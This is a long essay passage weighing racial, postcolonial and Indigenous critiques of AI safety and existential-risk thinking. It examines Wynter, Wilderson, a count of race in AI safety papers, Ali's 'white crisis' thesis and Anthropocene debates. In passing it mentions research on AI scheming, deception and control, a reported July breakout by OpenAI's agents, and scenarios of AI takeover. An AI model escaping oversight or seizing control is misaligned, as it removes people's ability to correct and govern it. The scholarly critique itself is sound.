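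E-International Relations' *Afro-pessimism, Fugitivity, and the Border to Social Death* describes White people as the "senior" partners of civil society, immigrants of colour as its "junior" partners, and Black people as outside both civil society and Humanity. Frank B. Wilderson III's *Afropessimism*, a statement on his website, calls the relation between Black people and Humanity an antagonism, which the parties could not settle, rather than a conflict, which they could. The website lists Wynter among kindred thinkers, but she and Wilderson disagree on the central question of whether the category of the human must exclude anyone. Wynter believes that people could describe the human without ranking anyone below it, whereas Wilderson believes that the category exists only because it excludes Black people, so including them cannot repair it.

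If Wilderson is right, a project to save humanity would preserve the arrangement that keeps Black people socially dead. Hawkins, in *Afropessimism and the Specter of Black Nihilism*, reports Wilderson's conclusion that nothing could redress their condition short of the "End of the World". The world that has to end is a social order, so Wilderson is not welcoming extinction, which would kill Black people with everyone else and redress nothing. "Humanity" in his sense is a status that a member of the species can lack. An Afropessimist could agree that a hostile AI would kill every human being and still deny that Black people had ever belonged to the "we" trying to stop it.

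Patterson does not accept this use of his work. According to a book review on Bunk, a history website, he does not think African Americans are now in a state of social death, and he has called his influence on Afropessimism "ironic". The sociologist Loïc Wacquant objects in New Left Review's *Some Sociological Notes* that Patterson treats slavery as an extreme form of domination that need not involve race, so his account is a poor foundation for a theory that equates Blackness with slavery.

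Afropessimists can reply that emancipation was never completed. n+1's *Fire in the Hold* describes Saidiya Hartman's idea of an "afterlife of slavery", visible in state violence against Black people and in everyday prejudice. Both are good evidence that emancipation remains incomplete. Wilderson makes the much stronger claim that the idea of the human could not exist without anti-Black violence, and it is hard to see what change in law, wealth or daily life he would accept as evidence against it.

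The choice between Wynter and Wilderson has practical consequences. Silva and Oduro want Black communities to be able to hold AI developers and regulators to account, and they close with Wynter's hope of securing the well-being of the whole species. Such reforms make sense if people can remake the category of the human. On Wilderson's account, a company that added racial discrimination to its list of serious risks would not change the underlying relation.

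### Whether an idea's origin settles its use

Even if Wynter is right about every episode, her history concerns where an idea came from, and people often put old ideas to new uses. By her own account, the redescription of the human that helped to justify slavery also made modern science and medicine possible, yet medicines work on people whom Sepúlveda would not have called rational. People might likewise use "humanity" without its original exclusions. Black humanists have long used the word to challenge the people who excluded them from it.

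The case of Las Casas shows that an idea's origin guarantees neither good nor bad uses of it. He defended the Indians in the name of a universal Christianity, arguing that they had rational souls like anyone else's. He also proposed importing enslaved Africans to replace them, because he believed that the traders had acquired them lawfully. When he learned otherwise he repented bitterly, but by then the trade was continuing regardless. His universal "we" gave him grounds to defend the Indians, and later to condemn himself for his proposal, but it did not stop him from making it.

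Wynter has an answer to the charge that she judges ideas by their origins, because her argument also concerns how people use them now. On her account, astronomers became free to report whatever they found in the heavens once the powerful no longer used the order of the heavens to justify their rank. People still use ideas about human merit to justify who gets what, so she expects those ideas to remain distorted.

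This reply is fair, and it means that critics of AI safety need evidence that people now use "humanity" to put some lives above others. Warning that a superintelligence would kill everyone does not do this. But decisions about which dangers receive money, or which test results delay a product, do favour some people over others, whatever the decision-makers intend. Recent decisions by companies and funders are therefore better evidence on this point than events in the sixteenth century.

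Wynter's argument also raises a difficulty for her own work. If scholars everywhere describe the world in ways that suit their society's idea of the human, the same should hold for her, and she counts herself among the "westernized intellectuals". She answers that people marginalized by a description see it more clearly, as lay scholars did under the medieval Church. This plausibly explains how people notice an exclusion, but it doesn't mean that the description they replace it with will be better. By her own account, the lay scholars replaced the ranking of clergy over laity with one that justified mass enslavement.

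### A narrow idea of the human, or a division of labour

AI safety researchers can defend their narrow scope as specialization. Heart surgeons do not treat cancer, and nobody infers that they think cancer patients are less than human. Keeping a capable AI system under control takes different skills from auditing a hiring tool, and other people already do that auditing.

Silva and Oduro's categories give this defence some support. They put privacy, copyright and misinformation under ethics, along with discrimination. A novelist whose book a company has copied without permission may well belong to the comfortable class that Wynter calls Man, yet safety researchers leave the novelist's complaint to others too. If the division between safety and ethics simply depended on whose harm is at stake, as Silva and Oduro say, they should have found more of Man's everyday problems under safety.

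Silva and Oduro also concede that their definitions assign most research on racial bias to ethics, which makes its absence from safety "partly true by construction". They therefore also use measures that do not depend on how they sorted the papers, such as the words used in abstracts to describe racial harm. They chose a narrow definition of safety because it matches the risks companies have promised to act on. The *International AI Safety Report*, a large survey of the evidence backed by many governments, uses a broader one.

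The critics still have good answers to the comparison with surgeons. People who work on AI safety often say they are protecting humanity, whereas heart surgeons do not call their department "health". Hospital departments also have comparable standing, but under most company frameworks, signs that a model could help someone build a biological weapon can delay its release, while signs that it discriminates don't trigger any action.

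Several studies have found that filters for toxic language, and training meant to make models behave better, harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These are safety measures, yet the researchers who document the harm frame and publish it as ethics. Safety researchers are responsible for the side effects of their own work, and a division of labour is a poor excuse for leaving those effects to ethics researchers.

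Defenders usually argue from severity. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said in 2023 that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton called the prospect that digital intelligence will replace people "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Silva and Oduro quote both remarks as signs of whom the field leaves out. But neither remark depends on race. An argument based on the number of deaths would give equally low priority to the non-fatal troubles of white people, and Tegmark and Hinton want to keep everyone alive, including Black people.

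Severity does not explain the scope of the frameworks, though. They cover chemical attacks and crippled power grids, which could be disastrous for a city but leave humanity as a whole intact. Companies that include dangers of that size cannot exclude discrimination on the ground that only extinction matters. They would have to compare the harms, and an AI system that wrongly denied medical care to a large part of a population could kill more people than many chemical attacks. This is the strongest argument that something other than severity shapes the list.

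The choice of which harms count as safety problems need not come from a narrow idea of the human. Engineers may prefer harms they can test for in a laboratory, governments worry about weapons, and founders hire people who share their concerns. Any of these could produce the same list of harms. Silva and Oduro are right that the people who set the scope of safety decide whose harm leads to action, but it doesn't follow that these people have Wynter's Man in mind.

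The division of labour also works only if other researchers deal adequately with racial harm. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (Smith, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 91 empirical papers on generative AI and Black communities, along with 28 articles and reports for a wider public. The articles and reports traced the harms to history and institutions. In the empirical papers, researchers mostly measured bias, looked for its causes only in the training data, and proposed technical fixes. Safety researchers who say that others are dealing with racial harm are therefore relying on colleagues who mostly address only a small part of it.

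## What 69,290 conference papers show about race in AI safety research

Silva and Oduro tested their use of Wynter by counting papers. If safety researchers treat one kind of person as the whole of humanity, harm to Black people should be largely missing from what they publish. They drew three predictions from this idea and named a result that would have refuted each one.

### How the study worked

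The dataset contains the titles and abstracts of main-track papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four are general machine-learning conferences (such as NeurIPS and ICML), three cover language technology, and three cover ethics and society. The ethics conferences are small and published only 2.5% of the papers.

Language models then sorted the papers in two stages. First, a model put each paper into one of four classes by its main focus: AI ethics, AI safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. It kept doubtful cases because the second stage could still remove them. Another model then read the 8,374 papers classed as ethics or safety and dropped those in which the subject was only a minor part. That left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. For each of these, the model recorded the methods, any harm to people that the abstract mentioned, the words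 used for that harm, and how the authors treated race.

| Expectation | Result that would have refuted it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Research on racial harm stays out of the conferences where safety research appears | Race-focused papers rise at machine-learning and language conferences alongside safety | 139 of 254 race-focused papers (55%) appeared at the three ethics conferences |
| Safety researchers rely on measurements of models | They use participants, deployed systems and audits about as often as ethics researchers do | 1.1% of safety papers drew on participants and 0.4% on audits, against 9.8% and 4.9% in ethics |
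| Researchers describe racial harm as bias, not as a safety problem | They describe it in safety terms | 3 of 254 race-focused papers did so |

To check the labels, Silva and Oduro had a second model, from a different developer, label samples of the same papers. The two sets of labels almost always matched on whether an abstract named Black communities. They matched much less often on whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to stay in the study, so the total of 2,182 safety papers is less certain than the race counts. One of the two researchers reviewed all 131 labels that differed and sided with the original in 96 cases. In four of the other 35, the original model had failed to mark a paper that named Black communities, so the true number of such papers is probably a little higher.

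Labelling texts with a language model can lead to wrong conclusions even when the labels look good. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The best models tested led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. But the risk fell as the real differences grew, and the differences between safety and ethics are very large.

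### What they found

Safety research grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics research stayed between 5% and 7% of the total, and safety overtook it in 2025. Race-focused ethics papers rose from 17 to 69 over the same years but remained 5% to 7% of ethics research.

Only 11.3% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of ethics abstracts. But the coding rules don't count catastrophic risk alone as such harm, so an abstract that mentioned only the risk of human extinction would be coded as mentioning none. The 11.3% therefore measures how often safety abstracts mention social harms such as discrimination, not whether safety researchers care if people live.

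Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset. One of the other two presents a method for looking inside image generators, with bias as one application, and the other draws on Indigenous thought in an argument about controlling very capable AI. None of the 2,182 papers names Black or African-diaspora communities.

### What the zero means

Ethics researchers rarely name Black communities either, doing so in 77 of 4,226 papers (1.8%), so the zero might be due to chance. The calculations below use Silva and Oduro's counts but are not theirs.

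At the ethics rate, about 40 of the 2,182 safety papers would name Black communities. That comparison is unfair to safety, though, because most safety abstracts describe how a model works and mention no social harm to anybody. A fairer one uses only the abstracts that do mention social harm, of which there are 3,286 in ethics and 246 in safety. If all 77 papers are among the 3,286, the rate is 2.3%, and about 6 of the 246 safety papers would name Black communities. The chance that none of them would is

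(1 − 77/3,286)^246 ≈ 0.003

or about 0.3%. The formula treats papers as independent draws, which they are not, since the same teams write several. Even so, luck is a poor explanation.

Only eight safety papers mention race. None of them names Black communities, but with so few papers, that absence tells us little more. Of the 442 ethics papers that mention race, roughly one in six names Black communities. At that rate, we would expect one or two of the eight safety papers to do so, and there would be a better than one-in-five chance that none would, so the main finding to explain is how rarely safety papers mention race at all.

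The validation was also a weak test of the finding that no safety papers named Black communities. Apart from the two race-focused papers, the second model re-read only 100 papers from the safety class. If 1% of safety papers did name Black communities, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that a random sample of 100 included none of them.

### How much depends on the definition of safety

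The 0.3% figure rules out chance as an explanation, but not the way Silva and Oduro sorted the papers. Their rules classify papers on social bias in language models as ethics, unless a paper treats the bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. They regard three measures as independent of this choice, but the three are not equally good.

The rate at which safety papers mention race depends on the rules for classifying papers. Classifying a paper about racist chatbots as ethics rather than safety lowers the rate within safety.

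The vocabulary measure is somewhat better, because the model recorded it separately from the class. But the model had access to each paper's class when it did so. Also, "bias" and "fairness" are typical ethics vocabulary, and the word "bias" is hard to avoid in a paper about racial bias.

Place of publication is the best of the three because it doesn't depend on how a paper was coded. About one in 12 papers at the ethics conferences focuses on race, compared with one in 170 at the language conferences and one in 1,800 at the machine-learning conferences, where most safety research appears. The gap is real, although the count leaves out any race-focused papers that the first model put under reliability or general machine learning. It is more a gap between kinds of conference than between mainstream and marginal ones, because Silva and Oduro count the language conferences as mainstream, and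 a third of all race-focused papers appeared there.

In 91 safety papers, researchers evaluate models for harm and trustworthiness, a category that explicitly includes biased and unfair outputs. Race is not a substantial topic in any of them, a result that is harder to attribute to the classification rules.

*Rethinking AI Safety* (2025), by Becerra Sandoval and Jing, is the one race-focused paper that both argues in safety terms and names Black communities. It appeared at an ethics conference. Comparisons of AI to cars usually involve seatbelts and traffic laws, but this paper adds the Green Book, a guide that told Black motorists where it was safe to stop. Seatbelts didn't help with that problem, so the example shows how "safety" can cover different dangers for different people.

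Under a wider definition of safety, race is no longer absent from AI safety research. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes a "Safety Conception", which counts any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety research. Every paper about racist algorithms is a safety paper on that definition. The paper contrasts it with a "Catastrophic Conception", which confines the field mainly to catastrophic harm from future systems.

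*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) defines safety to include discrimination and hate speech. A keyword search of papers from leading machine-learning and language conferences found that these were among the two largest safety topics. The counts are rough because the researchers could not check the matches by hand, and discrimination is much broader than race. But keyword errors alone could not explain so large a contrast with Silva and Oduro.

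Silva and Oduro took their narrow definition of safety from company frameworks, but companies use the word more broadly elsewhere. Chalkidis and Søgaard also searched seven leading developers' technical reports and model descriptions, and found discrimination among the main safety concerns from the start. Developers thus treat discrimination as a safety matter when they describe a model, but most leave it off the list of dangers that can delay a model. This inconsistency supports Silva and Oduro's complaint about the frameworks better than their count of papers does.

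### How separate the two fields are

It would matter less whether safety or ethics researchers wrote about race if the two groups worked closely together. Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 on safety or ethics, and mapped the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of those.

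Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations are between authors from the same field, either AI safety or AI ethics, and they call the divide a "schism". Their other numbers suggest a milder divide. Just over half of the authors in the network have papers that match keywords from both fields, which makes it odd to describe the two communities as cut off from each other. Roytburg and Miller also find that 88.1% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics authors run through the best-connected 5% of authors. But the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the field labels at random, so a few prolific people connect the whole network, regardless of field.

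In their 2025 preprint, 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author are connected within five steps, where each step is a shared paper. The figure is 23.6% for two safety authors and 15.0% for two ethics authors. An ethics researcher is therefore slightly more likely to be connected this closely to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. At seven steps, the gap between the fields is no longer statistically significant.

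Co-authorship doesn't measure what people read or cite, so the fields could be closer or further apart than it indicates. On these numbers, they are distinct communities with a good deal of co-authorship between them, which makes the absence of race from safety papers harder to explain by a lack of contact.

The two studies also define safety very differently. Silva and Oduro found 1,882 papers in their collection that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety. They had classed only 27% of these as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics. They suggest that readers who prefer a broader definition can add the reliability class to safety. This works for counting safety papers but not for the question about race, because they coded race only in papers classed as safety or ethics.

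Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, avoid part of this problem by sorting papers mainly by where they came from. They compared 1,770 papers from two ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, most of them from laboratories, research institutes and individual researchers. Terms for racial disparity were largely confined to the ethics papers, and the safety papers lacked methods for understanding and reducing bias. Because they did not use Silva and Oduro's rules, their result is independent support. They also found that safety abstracts were becoming more similar to ethics abstracts, though they warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound alike.

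### What the count can say about existential risk

Most of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's study are not about existential risk. Nearly three-quarters are about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 papers deal directly with the dangers that dominate public warnings: 14 on scheming and deception, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities, two on controlling untrustworthy systems and one on biological risk. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mostly peer-reviewed safety research, also found much work on practical problems with current systems.

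Twenty-eight papers are too few to support any conclusion about race. If they named Black communities at the same rate as the ethics papers, the expected number doing so would be only 0.5, and the chance of finding none would be about 60%. Some interpretability researchers are surely motivated by fear of extinction, but counting abstracts is not a way to identify them.

People who write about existential risk mostly publish in books, essays, journals and reports. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,437 documents on global catastrophic and existential risk, a literature that a sample of ten computing conferences largely misses. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh come closer to covering it, because their safety papers include work from the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. But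 they do not report results for these institutes separately.

Even a complete count would be hard to interpret. Someone who writes about a danger to everyone has no particular reason to name any community, and a paper about an asteroid would probably not name one either. Silva and Oduro did not count how often safety researchers mention women, Americans or the poor, so their numbers don't show whether the researchers omit Black people in particular or rarely mention any group. Silva and Oduro could answer that Man is the figure whom nobody needs to name. That may be true, but then not naming any group would count as evidence of Man in nearly every technical field.

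## Postcolonial arguments about whose world would end

Syed Mustafa Ali, a computing scholar at the Open University in Britain, looks to the history of religion and empire for where the fear of an AI apocalypse comes from and whom it serves. In *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”, or The Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he connects talk of existential risk to earlier periods in which white people feared for their dominance and spoke as if the West itself were doomed.

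### From a religious "we" to white crisis

Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology, uses the name "Apocalyptic AI" for a genre of popular books by robotics and AI researchers. In these books, the researchers promise that intelligent machines will create a paradise, and that people will eventually have to move their minds into machines to survive. Geraci traced these promises to Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of time, and wrote that they reflect "our traditionally religious concerns". Ali begins by asking who "our" refers to. Most people are neither Jewish nor Christian, so Geraci has attributed one tradition's concerns to everyone.

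Ali's own account has five premises:

1. "The world" does not mean the planet or everybody on it. It means the order that Europeans began to build in 1492, with the West at the centre and "the Rest" at the edge. The Crusades, which began in 1095, were the template.
2. From time to time, non-white people contest white dominance, and white people react with anxiety. Ali calls this "white crisis".
3. When people whom Europeans ranked as less than human contest the ranking, its beneficiaries change the terms and keep the order. "Christian" gave way to "European", then to "white", then to "Western". Ali calls this "algorithmic racism", because the same procedure runs again on new material.
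4. The people behind Apocalyptic AI are mostly white, male and Western, and their ideas descend from Christianity and the European Enlightenment.
5. Many of them hope to become more than human. As other people win recognition as human, the top rank moves up to the transhuman.

He concludes that readers should understand Apocalyptic AI and existential-risk talk as "a strategy, albeit perhaps merely rhetorical, for maintaining white hegemony".

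Ali's account of white crisis relies on the geographer Alastair Bonnett and on books such as Lothrop Stoddard's *The Rising Tide of Color: The Threat Against White World Supremacy* (1920). Bonnett found that British writers worried about the decline of the white race in the same decades when white supremacism was most open in public life, which means that people can sound frightened while they hold nearly all the power.

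The premise about who makes up the field has less support. Ali calls it "empirically demonstrable" and cites earlier work by himself and another critic, but he gives no figures. His example is the March 2017 "End of the World" issue of the British edition of *Wired*, which introduced "Earth's Guardians" who were "Here to Save Us". The photograph showed six people, all white Europeans, which is telling but a small sample. A full count could show that a narrow group speaks for humanity, which bears on the question of authority, but it couldn't explain why the group is afraid.

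Wynter thinks that Europeans replaced a religious description of the human with secular ones, but Ali (2024), in *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology*, thinks that they never left religion behind. On his account, they brought the place of God down to earth and tried to occupy it themselves. He calls this place "the God-spot", the top of the Great Chain of Being, an old ranking of all beings.

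Ali takes the idea that the sovereign is whoever can suspend the law from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist and Nazi party member. His example is the United States and China, which he says keep thwarting a UN ban on autonomous weapons and so put themselves above the law. He argues that if whiteness is now migrating into AI, and AI is to stand above human beings, then whiteness is moving toward the God-spot. He therefore wants people to think of AI "as white supremacy" and not merely as its tool.

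That last step makes the theory hard to apply, because if AI simply is white supremacy, it's unclear why it would matter who built a system, who owned it or what they used it for. But the 2024 article fills a gap, since writers who begin the story in 1492 tend to leave out Muslims, against whom Europeans had already defined themselves for centuries. Ali cites the historian Tomaž Mastnak, who found that both Sepúlveda and Las Casas had "the Turk" in mind in their dispute over the American Indians.

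Ali ends with Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, in which humans once fought a holy war against thinking machines. This ending is surprising because the people who now campaign hardest against thinking machines are often those who fear extinction.

### Whether a pattern is evidence of a strategy

In the abstract of the 2019 article, Ali argues that existential-risk talk should be understood as a strategy, but in the introduction he only wants to "explore the possibility". He also says that white crisis contributes to transhumanism but is not its sole cause.

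The words "merely rhetorical" are compatible with either the claim that people talk about existential risk in order to preserve white dominance or the claim that such talk helps preserve it, whatever the speakers intend.

The claim about intentions would need evidence such as letters, interviews or minutes of meetings. Ali infers it from a resemblance between AI fears and older Christian ones. But people at the bottom of the colonial order have used the same Christian stories, as Davidson (2024) shows in *The Apocalypse from Below*, a defence of some kinds of apocalyptic politics. Visions of the end of the world inspired Nat Turner's slave revolt in 1831. The Black socialist C. L. R. James read the Book of Revelation as the work of a Jew from a country under Roman rule who imagined Rome in ruins. If the same images can serve both slaveholders and slaves, finding them behind fears of AI doesn't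 show whose interests those fears serve.

The pattern also fits too many outcomes. Ali mentions other critics who think that machines are taking the low rank white people once assigned to everyone else, whereas he thinks that whiteness is moving up into the machine. Whether AI is placed below the human or above it, critics can interpret its position as a continuation of the old ranking.

Politics raises the same difficulty for Ali's theory. He lists Donald Trump's first election among the responses to white crisis, but the Indian novelist Arundhati Roy (2026) notes in *Apocalypse Now and Then* that Trump calls the extinction warnings a hoax. Ali could answer, and comes close to saying, that nationalism and transhumanism are parallel responses to one crisis. But if believing the warnings and mocking them both express white crisis, it is hard to think of an attitude toward them that would count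 against the theory.

The timing of public warnings about AI could count against Ali's claim that white crisis gives the transhumanist project its urgency. The 2020 protests against racism were among the largest in American history, but no wave of warnings followed them. That wave came in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. This is a crude test, but it suggests that people became afraid of AI because AI had improved.

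Ali also moves too quickly from people who make promises about AI to people who warn against it. The writers Geraci discusses look forward to life as software, so it makes some sense to say that they want to leave ordinary humanity behind. Some existential-risk writers, including Bostrom, share part of that hope. But the signatories of the 2025 appeal want to prohibit superintelligence, which would be an unlikely first step in a plan to move whiteness into AI.

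The claim about effects is more promising, though it may not depend on race. Roy compares how AI executives reacted to two critics. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because he feared that its work could annihilate the human race, they rushed to discuss his warning. They had not rallied to Timnit Gebru, who, by Roy's account, was fired by Google in 2020 for refusing to withdraw a paper on the environmental costs and racial bias of large language models. Roy suspects that extinction warnings make the technology look powerful, which will help the companies when they sell shares. Wallens (2026), in *Red Lines*, likewise argues that the industry's apocalyptic claims conceal reactionary aims.

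Ali thinks critics who blame capitalism alone miss the role of race. Yet the executives would have behaved in much the same way if they simply preferred talking about a future danger to answering complaints about their products. Their warnings can also cost them money, now that the plaintiffs in the November lawsuit are using those warnings as evidence.

Hobson's *Existential security* (2023) examines where the reasoning of existential-risk scholars may lead, using Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" as an example. Bostrom suggests that some future invention might make it so easy to destroy civilisation that only extreme policing could prevent it. Hobson warns that the result could be surveillance of the whole planet. This is a better way to criticise effects because readers can check the warning against Bostrom's proposals without guessing at his motives, and can then ask whom the police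 would watch first.

Ali holds that the plausibility of Apocalyptic AI should be judged politically, not philosophically or scientifically, which would put the subject beyond empirical checking. But no theory of whiteness could have predicted or ruled out that OpenAI's agents would break out in July.

### Worlds that have already ended

Other critics accept that the end of the world is a serious subject but disagree about when it happens. In *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020) ask, "Whose world, exactly, is expected to end?" They examine popular writing on human extinction and global catastrophe, much of it by scientists and journalists, and conclude that it is really about "securing white futures". They prefer the futures that Black and Indigenous writers and other people of colour have imagined.

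One of Mitchell and Chaudhury's examples is a 2008 book chapter by the American economist Robin Hanson, which considers how a hundred survivors of a global disaster might rebuild civilisation. They would be too few to run an industrial economy and might have to start by hunting and gathering. Hanson therefore suggested it might make sense to "stock a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers", provided they were disciplined enough to wait there peacefully until it was time to come out. Mitchell and Chaudhury write that he "quite literally" suggests imprisoning and enslaving people of colour so that whiteness can regenerate. Hanson replies in *Bizarre Accusations* that he meant to hire them. He adds that he didn't much care what race the survivors were, and asks how repopulating the world with people of colour would promote whiteness.

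Hanson is right about this. The passage doesn't mention force, and he suggests rotating people in and out so that they can keep up their skills at home. His plan would also make foragers the ancestors of all later humanity, which fits poorly with an aim of securing a white future.

Mitchell and Chaudhury do identify a fault in the passage, though they go on to overstate their case. Hanson treats human history as a progression from foraging to farming to industry, and he wants foragers in the refuge so that somebody can repeat it. He doesn't ask whether people who had kept their own way of life throughout the industrial age would want to rebuild it after it collapsed. This is a good objection on the question of value, and it doesn't depend on any claim about Hanson's hidden motives.

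Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher, describes life after catastrophe in *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018), which is about climate change, not AI. He objects to stories in which a stable present gives way to a dreadful future, because many Indigenous peoples have already lived through what those stories predict: ecosystem collapse, species loss, economic crashes, forced relocation and cultural disintegration.

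Whyte's main example is his own people, the Potawatomi, who belong to the Anishinaabe peoples of the Great Lakes. The Anishinaabe used to change their political institutions with the seasons. Clans, bands and villages held authority at different times of the year, depending on what the land and water provided. American settlers claimed the land and made laws to end this system. They forced some communities to move to Kansas and Oklahoma, where the climate was different and people no longer lived among the plants and animals they knew. Whyte often discusses such losses with Preston Hardison, a policy analyst for the Tulalip Tribes. They think that when a community can no longer reach a species it depends on, the loss is comparable to that species going extinct.

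Whyte thinks the ancestors of today's Anishinaabe would see the present as a dystopia, but he doesn't conclude that the future is unimportant. The Anishinaabe word *aanikoobijigan* means both ancestor and descendant, and Whyte describes deciding what to do by imagining what past and future generations would say about it. Other people were taking distant descendants seriously long before philosophers at Oxford took up the subject, and didn't need to estimate how many there would be to do so.

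### The end of a world and the end of the species

The claim that the world has already ended is true if "the world" means a people's shared life, including its institutions, language and ties to a place, but not if it means the human species.

The destruction of a people's world has something in common with human extinction, but it usually leaves survivors, who can mourn that world, rebuild parts of it and demand their land back. After extinction, nobody could do any of this. Extinction would also end every world that has survived conquest, and every attempt to revive one that didn't. An Anishinaabe family that has kept its language alive through two centuries of American rule has at least as much to lose from extinction as a family in California.

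Past catastrophes therefore do not make extinction less likely or less bad, and some of the critics agree. In *Extinction*, Theriault and Mitchell (2020) object that writers on mass extinction portray humanity as one undifferentiated victim and hide the colonial violence behind the losses. But they add that they are "not asking readers to disregard dire warnings".

A person can want to prevent human extinction and also want "the world" in Ali's sense, the order that began in 1492, to end. The question "whose world?" matters most for plans to survive a catastrophe, because they have to specify what the survivors should restore. Critics who propose other futures face the question too. Chipato and Chandler examine decolonial, Indigenous and Black visions of the future, and warn that these can reproduce the modern habits of governing and disciplining people that they were supposed to replace.

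The history of conquest is most relevant to the AI takeover that Christiano warns about, a catastrophe short of extinction. Whyte describes communities whose power to act together has been drastically reduced by the United States. They have little say over their environment, and schools barely teach their history. A takeover that left people alive would be far more like this than like an asteroid strike, though Whyte does not make that comparison. People who have lived under such rule know something about how it works, for example that newcomers can destroy a political system by acting as if its rules did not exist.

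Existential-risk writers who count such a takeover as an existential catastrophe also face a problem. If it would be terrible for all peoples to lose control of their future, it must have been terrible for one people to lose control of theirs. The two cases differ in scale and perhaps in permanence, but it is hard to see how the smaller one could be a "mere ripple".

It also matters who gives a warning, although this has no bearing on whether the warning is justified. Davidson defends apocalyptic movements of oppressed people because their visions can open up political choices, and he rejects those of the powerful, who tend to close choices off. On this view, a warning from the head of an AI company should make people look carefully at what that person wants to do about the danger.

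### The dispute over the Anthropocene "we"

Scholars of climate change had much the same argument about "we" some years earlier. The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the geological epoch in which humans have become a main force shaping the planet. The name comes from *anthropos*, Greek for "human", so it seems to imply that the whole species is responsible.

The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty was an unlikely defender of this way of speaking. He became known in postcolonial studies for criticising the treatment of Europe's history as everyone's. But in a 2009 essay, which Eurozine has published as *The climate of history*, he admitted that twenty-five years of reading Marxist and postcolonial theory had not really prepared him for global warming.

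Chakrabarty's argument depends on a distinction between biological and geological agents. Every human being is a biological agent, who eats, has children and passes on diseases, but people are geological agents only collectively. They acquired that power unintentionally, once there were enough of them with enough technology to change the atmosphere. Historians of capitalism can explain how this happened, but on Chakrabarty's view they can't fully explain what it means for a species to threaten the conditions of its own existence. The abstract of the essay's Polish version, *Klimat historii. Cztery tezy*, therefore calls for a "species history of humans" to supplement the history of capital.

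Malm and Hornborg (2014), in *The geology of mankind?*, reply that humankind in general neither created the fossil-fuel economy nor keeps it going. They think that talking about the species as a whole is bad analysis and hinders action, presumably because if everyone is to blame, nobody in particular has to stop. Rob Nixon raises a related worry in *The Anthropocene*, asking what the geological record will reveal about the "unequal weight of human communities". A geologist in the distant future might find the carbon and plastic but be unable to tell that some people produced a hundred times more than others.

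The critics also attacked Chakrabarty's remark that the climate crisis has no lifeboats for the rich, arguing that rich people have insurance, fireproof houses and cars in which to escape. Chakrabarty (2016), in *Whose Anthropocene?*, agrees that climate change hurts poor people more and will continue to in the near future. But he argues that rich and poor "are not affected in the same way, but they are all affected", and that runaway warming would be a disaster for the grandchildren of the rich as well. He finds it ironic that scholars on the left share the belief of some rich people that money will always buy a way out. If it would, he asks, why should rich countries, which have never been known for their altruism, do anything about the climate?

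Chakrabarty answers the charge of false universalism by arguing that people should both zoom in to see which human beings cause the damage and which suffer from it, and zoom out to see what the species as a whole is doing to the planet. He still wants "postcolonial vigilance" against universal terms that hide particular interests. Posthumanist critics, including Claire Colebrook, object to his "we" on other grounds.

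Zooming in and out is good advice, but it can hide that the two sides are partly arguing about different things. Malm and Hornborg are mainly concerned with who caused the damage, while Chakrabarty's point about lifeboats concerns who will suffer from it, which can include people who did not cause it. Chakrabarty also claims that all human beings, rich and poor, put pressure on the biosphere. His critics have the better case here, since a subsistence farmer puts very little pressure on it.

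The distinction between causing a danger and being exposed to it is much sharper for AI than for climate change. Billions of people burn fuel or eat food grown with it, so there is a little truth in saying that "we" are changing the climate. Only a small number of people build the most capable AI systems, and most of them work for a handful of companies. More than a billion people use AI, and the companies trained their models on text from many more, but neither group decided to build a superintelligence. Chakrabarty's account of how a species becomes an agent through its numbers does not apply to AI.

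On the other hand, the "we" who would suffer in an AI catastrophe is closer to universal than the "we" harmed by climate change. Warming does its harm gradually, and wealth can protect people from some of it. Roy mentions that AI executives have built bunkers stocked with food and ammunition, which might be useful in a riot or a pandemic but not against an AI that set out to take the land beneath them.

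The builders of AI share the risk of extinction with everyone but keep much of the reward, so self-interest may not make them careful. Chakrabarty's argument from self-interest would suggest that they will be careful because they would die with everyone else, and it should work better for AI than for the climate. But suppose a new system has a 5% chance of killing every human being and a 95% chance of making its owners the richest people in history. The owners might accept those odds. A farmer in Malawi faces the same 5% risk and may get very little in return. The builders have not asked her whether she accepts the odds, though she might if the system also cured malaria.

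## Whether a threat to everyone hides unequal exposure to harm

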